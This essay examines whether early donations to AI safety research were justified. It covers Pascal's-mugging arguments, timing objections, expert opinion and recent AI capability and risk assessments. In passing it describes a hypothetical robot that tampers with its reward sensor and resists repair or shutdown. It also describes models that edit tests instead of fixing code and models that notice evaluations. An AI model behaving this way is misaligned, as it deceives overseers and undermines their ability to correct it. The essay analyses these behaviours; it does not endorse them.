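Matthews needed only to show that nobody could tell whether a donation to MIRI did more good than one to fight malaria. Advocates had the harder task of showing that it did. For those who relied on the far future, almost any positive probability was enough, which made the "tiny chance" argument so tempting. Those who did not want to rely on it needed a small but quite ordinary probability. To match malaria nets, the roughly $500,000 that the Singularity Institute spent each year around 2011 had to have about a 1 in 48 million chance of preventing extinction,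 counting only people alive at the time.

This is even lower than Wiblin's lowest figure for a campaign volunteer, so the comparison shows that such odds need not be Pascalian. But the volunteer has better grounds for the estimate, because elections happen regularly and anyone can look up how close they were and how many people campaigned. The volunteer also knows which candidate the work is meant to help. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk. When the chance of helping is 1 in 48 million, a slightly larger chance of doing harm makes the work harmful on balance.

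### Whether it is rational to ignore tiny probabilities

People still disagree about which probability in the case for AI risk is tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what people who work on AI safety said when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. Their answers included 10%, 20% and 50%, and occasionally 99%. The paper also gives its own guess of about 1%, which is roughly the share of people in the United States who are in prison.

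A reader replied that critics usually mean a different number, the probability that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction this century lowers that probability, which strengthens the comparison with Pascal's wager. Thorstad's point that risk accumulates over the centuries supports this reply. Defenders of prioritizing the far future can answer that even a 1% chance of Bostrom's 10^52 lives leaves 10^50 expected lives. But anyone willing to act on a 1% chance has to say whether a chance of one in a trillion would also be enough.

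Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however small, of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He did not find it appealing in itself but argued that the alternatives are worse. For example, people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect.

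Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a more even-handed result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). They imagined a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is 0.999^50,000, or about 2 in 10^22, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

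Accepting every trade is reckless, while stopping at some point is timid, because it means refusing a slightly greater risk however large the reward. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three defects, so neither acting on tiny probabilities nor refusing to act on them is a simple mistake for a donor.

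The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probability instead of the decision rule. Very few people can decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so the prior probability of being one of them should fall as that number rises. A mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this the best approach he had seen, but noticed that it could make people impossible to persuade. If the prior is one in 10^(10^100), even seeing the mugger tear a burning hole in the sky would not be enough evidence to believe the claim.

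Yudkowsky thought the real future did not raise this problem. If it could contain about 10^80 centuries of life, and the 100 billion people who have lived so far decide what happens to it, the prior probability of being one of those people is about 10^-68. He argued that what we see around us is enough evidence to overcome that prior, because almost nobody but an early inhabitant of Earth would see it. Being one of perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to a project that saves the future is less likely by only another factor of 10 million. But seeing that they live on Earth and have made a donation gives a donor no evidence that the project will work.

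The problem can also arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. If buying the pint raised the probability of a future with 10^52 lives by only 10^-40, it would save a trillion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky's advice to look for a project with better odds gives donors a reason to choose AI research over the pint, but not over malaria nets if every project that might affect the far future turns out to have tiny odds.

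In practice, many effective altruists limit how far they follow arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. Even Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to charities that work on existential risk, and admitted that he could not justify the limit. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes a norm of treating a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical as a sign that something has gone wrong. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from September 2015, proposed that some probabilities are so small that they violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, though its author conceded that the cut-off for ignoring them remained somewhat arbitrary.

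Any reasonable cut-off would have to be very low, because people sensibly prepare for quite unlikely events. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. A given engine therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a four-hour flight, yet airliners carry more than one engine and pilots train for a failure. Airlines can work out how much this preparation is worth because engines have failed often enough for people to measure the rate.

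## Was it too early to work on AI safety?

A donor could think AI quite likely to cause a catastrophe and still see no point in paying for safety research in 2015. Some sceptics thought advanced AI was too far away to matter yet. Others thought that current research would not apply to the systems people eventually built, or that no amount of funding could solve the problem. People often failed to distinguish these doubts, although they lead to different advice. If AI is distant or its design unknown, a donor can wait and reconsider later, but if the problem is insoluble, waiting does not help and the only protection is not to build advanced AI.

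### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about fears that AI might wipe out the human race. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng answered that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation might be a pressing problem once people had colonized Mars, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He added that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he didn't know.

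Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, gave a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer, he added that almost all the value of recent AI came from programs that learned from examples people had labelled, and that these were in limited supply. He feared that policymakers were already spending resources on "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for machines to take people's jobs. He was still making the Mars comparison in March 2016, at a San Francisco conference that Higginbotham (2016) covered in *The Google of China Says Robots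 Will Take Your Job*. Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that same month.

In the Quora answer, Ng wrote that researchers all hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels and that none of them could predict when it would come. If so, it might come soon, which weakens the comparison to cities on Mars.

Scott Alexander answered the objection that it was too early to work on AI safety in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long the work takes. The surveys Bostrom cited put human-level AI about 25 years away, while philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's wager without finding a general solution. AI researchers had also underestimated how long problems would take. In 1956 they allowed two months for teaching computers to understand human language.

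Alexander also noted that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. The comparison shows that the world could afford some research, but not that a donor should fund it instead of bed nets. Alexander accepted that he needed a stronger argument for treating AI risk as a priority alongside curing diseases.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. More concretely, he suggested that AI would qualify if it could do the jobs that earn over half the world's wages at a similar cost, or do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a change. He held the 10%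 estimate with moderate confidence, and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would not push it below 1%.

He gave little weight to surveys of researchers, because he suspected that most people had answered them off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They considered whether every human ability would need its own invention or a few general methods would cover most of them. Recent results favoured general methods. On a standard image-recognition test, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had produced most of that improvement and had also worked for speech, Go and Atari games.

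The advisers and three colleagues then listed the kinds of reasoning AI still lacked. The list did not seem very long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined estimates suggested 10% or more.

Karnofsky insisted that his estimate was more than a refusal to rule something out. He would have given a lower number if the list had been longer or the advisers more pessimistic. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. But he acknowledged that the advisers were his friends, and most of the conversations were undocumented, so a sceptic had little to check. He also admitted that he might well have believed the researchers who wrongly predicted rapid progress before the mid-1970s. Karnofsky agreed with Ng that some forms of AI might be centuries away, but he had found no systematic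 argument for expecting it.

A decade later, there is much better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

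Most of these tasks involve software. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check this finding any better than they could check Karnofsky's conversations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of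 the evidence METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research. Davidson considered it only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

Forecasters still disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel when AI would outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century.

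Transformative AI has not arrived, but the 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast run until May 2036, and no single outcome can prove a 10% forecast right. The objection that AI was too distant depended on it being so far off that nobody needed to start preparing in 2015, and that was wrong. Even the Institute's panel expects the AI that Ng thought might be hundreds or thousands of years away to arrive within about 35 years of his interview. Donors in 2015 could not have known this, but they could have known that nobody had good grounds for ruling it out.

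### Facebook before the Internet

Karnofsky raised a different objection when he compared early work on AI safety to trying to design Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, existed. Such an attempt would have failed however soon the Internet was coming. He first used the comparison in a 2011 phone call with Tallinn, in which they also discussed Tallinn's image of defusing a bomb. Karnofsky imagined people who know nothing about bombs and are not sure whether a bomb squad is on its way. He thought they would not help the squad by thinking up suggestions for it, and should work on another important problem instead.

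Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he felt like a patient with a terminal illness. He thought that even if this was not the ideal time to build safety tools, doing nothing was much worse. But his sense of urgency did not show that early safety work would succeed, and Karnofsky wanted to spend the effort where people understood the problem, not to do nothing.

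In another version of the argument, readers of Alexander's blog suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. The example slightly understates what was possible at the time. In 1945 Claude Shannon wrote a classified report on the mathematics of secret codes. Its main results still hold, although they would not stop anyone from exploiting a bug in a web browser.

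Yudkowsky conceded part of the objection. He and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky saying he had never had much hope that MIRI could hand a set of results to some project 30 years later and make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser made a prediction that turned out to be good but was unfavorable to MIRI's research. He said the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning," quite unlike anything people would build if safety came first.

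Steinhardt thought there was more room for compromise. In his view, the more technical safety work people did, the later in a project they could add safety. Designing for safety from the start would need less technical work but much more persuasion.

Ord, who wanted people to work on existential risk, wrote the best analysis of the question, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, in July 2014. He compared planning for the future to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may later learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that they had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that regulation would have done more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

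Other work is worth more if it is done early. Ord's examples were correcting a movement's course, improving its members' skills, and recruiting. Money invested at 3% a year roughly doubles in 25 years, while a movement that grows by 10% a year becomes about eleven times as large in that time. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might damage the movement. He also saw some reason to start early on research that has to be done in stages, but was unsure how many years ahead it needed to begin.

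He therefore agreed with much of what the sceptics said about research, but not that donors should ignore the cause. He also thought some early research was worthwhile, because it could show whether the risk was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, and because a movement with nothing concrete to work on would be hard to sustain. His advice depended on having 25 to 35 years. In 12 years, a movement growing 10% a year would only about triple, and people would have less time to wait for better information.

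Alexander doubted that later researchers would always be better informed. In hundreds of millions of years, animals never evolved protection against heroin, which affects rats much as it affects people, because the drug did not exist until people learned to make it. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, designers who had studied only weak AI would likewise miss a flaw. This is a good reason not to rely on last-minute testing, but it does not show that people in 2015 could find the flaw. Alexander was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible.

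He wanted researchers to study problems that would affect many kinds of mind, not to write a conscience for the AI of 2075. He pointed out that physicists already know the speed of light will be the main obstacle to going faster, even though nobody can build a spaceship that approaches it.

Karnofsky gave up his objection in a second post that May, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that he had once put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. He now gave it less weight because AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was plenty worth doing however long AI took to arrive.

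Early safety research is most likely to be relevant if transformative AI arrives soon, which is also when people would have the least time to do anything else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that research done in 2016 has a 1 in 5 chance of being relevant if it does, but only a 1 in 100 chance if AI comes later. The research then has a 2.9% chance of being relevant overall (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), and more than two thirds of that comes from the case where AI arrives within 20 years.

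### What researchers could study in 2016

Karnofsky listed several problems that people could already work on. One was value learning, which MIRI also considered vital. A common approach was inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Inferring the right reward is difficult because several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a woman who drinks coffee every morning may like the taste or may need to stay awake. If she needs to stay awake, a machine that assumes she likes the taste could wrongly bring her decaf.

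To explain reward tampering, he described DeepMind's Atari player, a reinforcement learning system whose reward was the game score. It could only press controller buttons, so the way to raise its score was to play well.

Such a system might control a robot that cleans ten rooms a day and earns one point per room, or 1,000 points in 100 days. Its sensor might be able to report up to 1,000 points a day, and the robot might need ten days to learn how to rewire it. If the robot earned nothing while learning and then reported the maximum for the other 90 days, it would collect 90,000 points without cleaning any rooms. This is the better plan by the only measure its designers gave it. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or repairing the sensor.

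A penalty for cheating does not solve the problem, because the penalty also reaches the robot through the sensor it now controls. Testing may not reveal the danger either, because a robot too simple to understand its own sensor will clean the rooms as intended. Karnofsky described the research problem as designing a system that pursues a real-world goal it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that represents that goal.

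Alexander had described the same failure a year earlier. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate them and lose interest in everything else. He also remembered hearing about a program that was supposed to evolve useful code but evolved code that set its own score to an absurdly high number.

In June 2016 Karnofsky added a link to a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had advised him on his forecast, wrote it with Christiano and others. The paper describes five ways a learning system can cause accidents, and it too uses a cleaning robot as an example.

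| Problem | What can go wrong with a cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because going around would take longer |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| Oversight that people can afford | It throws away something valuable because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
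| Unfamiliar surroundings | It uses habits from one building in another where they are dangerous |

Researchers could run experiments on these problems with the systems they had, without a superintelligence or a theory of how one would work.

The objection that early work would not fit later AI systems was therefore only partly right. Developers of today's AI have made little use of MIRI's mathematics, as Karnofsky had predicted. The problems on the 2016 lists have stayed much more relevant. Programmers now see a small version of reward tampering when a model rewarded for passing tests edits the tests instead of fixing the code. The difficulty of checking every answer became more pressing once models could produce work faster than people could read it.

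But Amodei and his colleagues wrote their list after deep learning had taken off, and they knew much better than anyone in 2011 what kind of machine to worry about. That supports Ord's view that research improves as the danger becomes clearer. The idea that a machine might seize control of its own reward was older, and it remained relevant because it did not depend on how anyone built the machine.

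### Whether anyone could solve the problem

Karnofsky had put the third objection most bluntly in 2012, when he wrote that designing safe goals for an all-powerful machine was probably beyond even the best team. Alexander's example of Pascal's wager can support the same conclusion, because if philosophers have failed to solve it in 345 years, starting 25 years ahead may not be enough for AI safety.

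Someone who believes AI cannot be made safe has no reason to fund safety research, but that belief is not a reason to fund malaria nets either. For them, the best donation may be one that helps stop AI from being built. A commenter on Alexander's post complained that people worried about AI always proposed making it friendly and never proposed not building it.

In 2016 Karnofsky thought research might reduce the risk of accidents directly or lead to methods that would. It might also improve existing systems and give people who cared about the danger something to work on together. He no longer asked whether anyone could guarantee a good outcome. He rated tractability only as reasonable and admitted that the effort might be futile. He also allowed that catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make the early work look like a waste.

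Recent experiments have had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas, though the training was quite different from the test. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can therefore change how a model behaves, but they can't yet count on the change to hold in situations they did not train for.

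Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed attempts by a company to judge how dangerous its own models were. The report found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument of the same kind. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models notice tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow. Both resemble what Alexander had warned about in 2015.

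Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that argument. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not do enough damage and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

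A safety argument that depends on models' limited ability gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

The objection that nobody can solve the problem remains open. The experiments count against its strongest form, because research has made existing models behave better. But neither Anthropic nor METR has shown that these methods will work on a machine that can outwit its testers, which was the case Karnofsky had in mind in 2012.

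### Whether the early work made a difference

Even if some early work was useful, other people might soon have done it anyway. Companies that train models by reinforcement learning would have discovered reward tampering when their models began to cheat. Having a name for the problem and some years of thought about it may have saved them time, but nobody has measured how much. A reader who replied to Matthews in 2026 raised the same doubt about policy. The reader wrote that safety advocates had probably contributed to Australia's plans for an AI safety institute, but that the government mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs, so it might have made the same decision without them.

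The effect on people is harder to dismiss, though just as hard to measure. Amodei had doubted the Institute's ideas since at least 2011. In 2013 he and Steinhardt were still questioning MIRI's plans, and in 2016 they helped write *Concrete Problems*. Years of argument with MIRI and its supporters may have drawn them to the subject, but the records don't establish the cause. They may have reached it through their own work on neural networks, or might have done so a few years later without those arguments.

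If the early advocates did bring such people into the field, they deserve some credit for what those people did for safety, and bear some responsibility if they also made AI arrive sooner. Nobody can say whether $1,000 given to MIRI in 2013 made a catastrophe less likely without knowing how large both effects were.

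## Did AI experts reject the concern?

Most donors could not judge the technical arguments about AI, but they could find out what AI researchers thought. In 2012, hardly any well-known researchers had publicly endorsed the Singularity Institute's warnings. Sceptics reasoned that if the danger were real, the people who built AI would be talking about it.

### The argument from silence

Karnofsky found this argument convincing for years. In a history of the period that he wrote for Open Philanthropy, he says he had felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas and had seen its lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise as the most important fact about it. He assumed that every important topic has a community of experts, and that if those experts ignored the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

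People often sensibly dismiss an alarming claim when experts in the field aren't worried about it. Someone who reads that a common drug is deadly, but finds that no doctor is worried about it, is usually right to keep taking it. Matthews still relied on this reasoning in 2015.

But experts' silence is evidence against a danger only if they have examined it. Suppose ten leading researchers have all done so, and each has a 70% chance of saying nothing in public if the danger is real and a 95% chance if it isn't. All ten would then stay silent about 3% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, which makes their silence about 21 times as likely if there is no danger. If only one of the ten has examined it, and the other nine would have said nothing either way, their silence is less than 1.4 times as likely if there is no danger.

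After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to suspect that AI was closer to the second case. His friends in the field gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

Researchers had reasons to be cautious. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander quoted Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Alexander also quoted David McAllester, a professor in Chicago who took the danger seriously but wrote that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. People who do not expect human-level AI have little reason to ask whether it would be dangerous.

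AI experts gave mixed answers when they were asked about the risk. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll, published by Donald Michie in 1973, of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming."

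### The endorsements of 2014 and 2015

The public silence began to break in 2014. Stephen Hawking wrote The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though the headline names only Hawking. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They thought humanity was treating AI much as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades, and we had just told them to call when they got here and promised to leave the lights on.

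Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. He, Hawking and Tegmark were already advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, as CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* notes. Their article therefore did not show that the concern had spread to people with no connection to the cause.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and Miles Brundage later reviewed it favourably in the journal *Futures*, in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat," a phrase quoted in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI wrote in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that Bostrom's book seemed to have heavily influenced both Musk's and Hawking's comments. If so, their warnings largely repeated Bostrom's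 argument.

The conversation in MIRI's title took place that November on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. Several contributors dismissed the danger, and MIRI complained that some of them had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. Russell (2014) gave the most important reply in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that the concern was a machine's ability to make decisions that serve its goal very well, not "spooky emergent consciousness", and that this goal may not match human values. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he expected capable machines to protect themselves and acquire resources.

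Russell then argued that if a machine controls many quantities and its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides a factory's $100 million budget between production and waste filters, and its designers score it only on how much the factory produces. As long as each extra dollar yields more goods, the highest-scoring plan spends all $100 million on production and nothing on filters. The machine could harm people downstream without any hostility toward them, because their health is not part of its score.

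Some people argued that AI would pose no conceivable risk for centuries. Russell replied that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had declared atomic energy impractical less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell also expected household robots and self-driving cars to need much of the human value system, so he considered research on giving machines those values worthwhile long before superintelligence existed.

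Russell's endorsement deserved more weight than Hawking's or Musk's because he had co-written the standard textbook on AI and gave an argument that other researchers could check.

In January 2015 many more AI experts joined in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January, where AI researchers from universities and companies met experts in economics, law and ethics. The organizers barred journalists and did not let anyone share another person's remarks without permission. Tallinn, already a MIRI donor, paid for the event, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH.

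An open letter followed, and more than 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also signed. The blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) notes that LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures in deep learning, signed too, as did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI.

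The list of experts was impressive, but they had only called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, which was much weaker than Bostrom's thesis. Losing control of advanced machines was one of many subjects in the research plan that accompanied the letter. Yudkowsky and LeCun could therefore both sign, although LeCun was among the best-known sceptics about AI risk. The press again blurred the difference between fame and expertise. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) named Hawking, Tallinn and Musk before any AI researcher.

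Karnofsky and his colleagues did not know how many signatories wanted research on losing control of machines, but they saw a reason for concern either way. If the signatories did want it, outsiders should take the problem more seriously. If not, they had signed without explaining their doubts, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. The second inference is weak, because people often sign a broad letter when they agree with its main request, without studying every document attached to it.

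The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a worldwide research program. That July, the Institute used his money and Open Philanthropy's to make its first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects. Some researchers studied how machines could learn what people want by watching them, while others studied autonomous weapons or AI's effect on jobs. The money let academics work on AI safety without giving up an ordinary research career. It also gave them a financial reason to speak well of the subject, so endorsements after 2015 are somewhat less independent than Russell's.

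### Researchers who disagreed

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam collected opposing views in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all expressed concern, were not AI researchers, and quoted four people who were.

Etzioni thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a smart computer would create its own goals. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, although Karnofsky later recalled that he had seen no AI researcher use a similar argument. Andrew Ng said most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to consciousness, and Naam said nobody would want to buy a self-driving car that might ask for a raise. Michael Littman of Brown University worried about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations,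 but considered it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on people.

These replies do not answer Russell, because the factory machine has no consciousness and its designers gave it its goal. Alexander complained that the quotation from Etzioni missed the point, since Bostrom's worry was that a machine would keep pursuing the goal it already had.

Etzioni had a better argument about how far away such machines were. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, and that intelligence involved much more than handling situations with so much data. A student preparing for a school exam, for example, has far less to learn from. A reader of the LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* recalled that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety,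 though it was not about superintelligence.

LeCun mainly disagreed about urgency. He called the idea of runaway machine intelligence "so far out that we can write science fiction about it." When asked to clarify, he said people should still plan precautions against an AI uprising, however unlikely and distant, and set up ethics panels as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz said that fearing a virtual receptionist could lead to a machine takeover was like expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747. But he thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance was small.

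### Two readings of the same field

Alexander wrote *AI Researchers On AI Risk* partly to answer Naam. He listed ten prominent living researchers, and also Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had both predicted that machines would surpass people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written in his dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries.

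Alexander's list included people with strong views on either extreme risk or the near-term arrival of superhuman AI. It therefore shows that eminent researchers took superhuman AI seriously, but fewer of them had called it a threat to human survival. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed them as its heirs. Andrew Davison, who worked on robot vision, mostly discussed how soon such machines might come, though he said he was not in the "super-optimistic camp."

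Alexander thought that sceptics and advocates in the field both wanted a couple of bright people to start work on the problem, without anyone panicking or banning AI research, so he did not see them as opposing sides. He admitted that they differed on how quickly to act, and especially on whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody would have time to prepare.

A donor's decision depended mostly on that difference. MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford already had budgets of about $1 million a year each, enough to employ more than a couple of bright people. Someone who agreed with LeCun could have concluded that the world was already doing enough about AI risk and funded bed nets instead.

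Readers raised other objections in the comments. Harald K compared AI researchers who believed in superintelligence to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that optimists about such things are more likely to enter the field. This could explain why researchers expect AI to succeed, but not why they would fear the result. Another commenter, vV_Vv, said that Hawking and Musk had joined a public movement about AI risk while AI researchers had not. This was true of most researchers, but Russell advised two of the movement's organizations.

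Naam found four researchers for one side and Alexander found ten for the other. The field had thousands of researchers, so neither list shows what a typical one thought.

### What the surveys measured

In 2012 and 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)."

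| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
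| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% is a poor measure of opinion in mainstream AI research. More than two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, and many of them were committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors are a better guide, but only 29 of them replied. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly.

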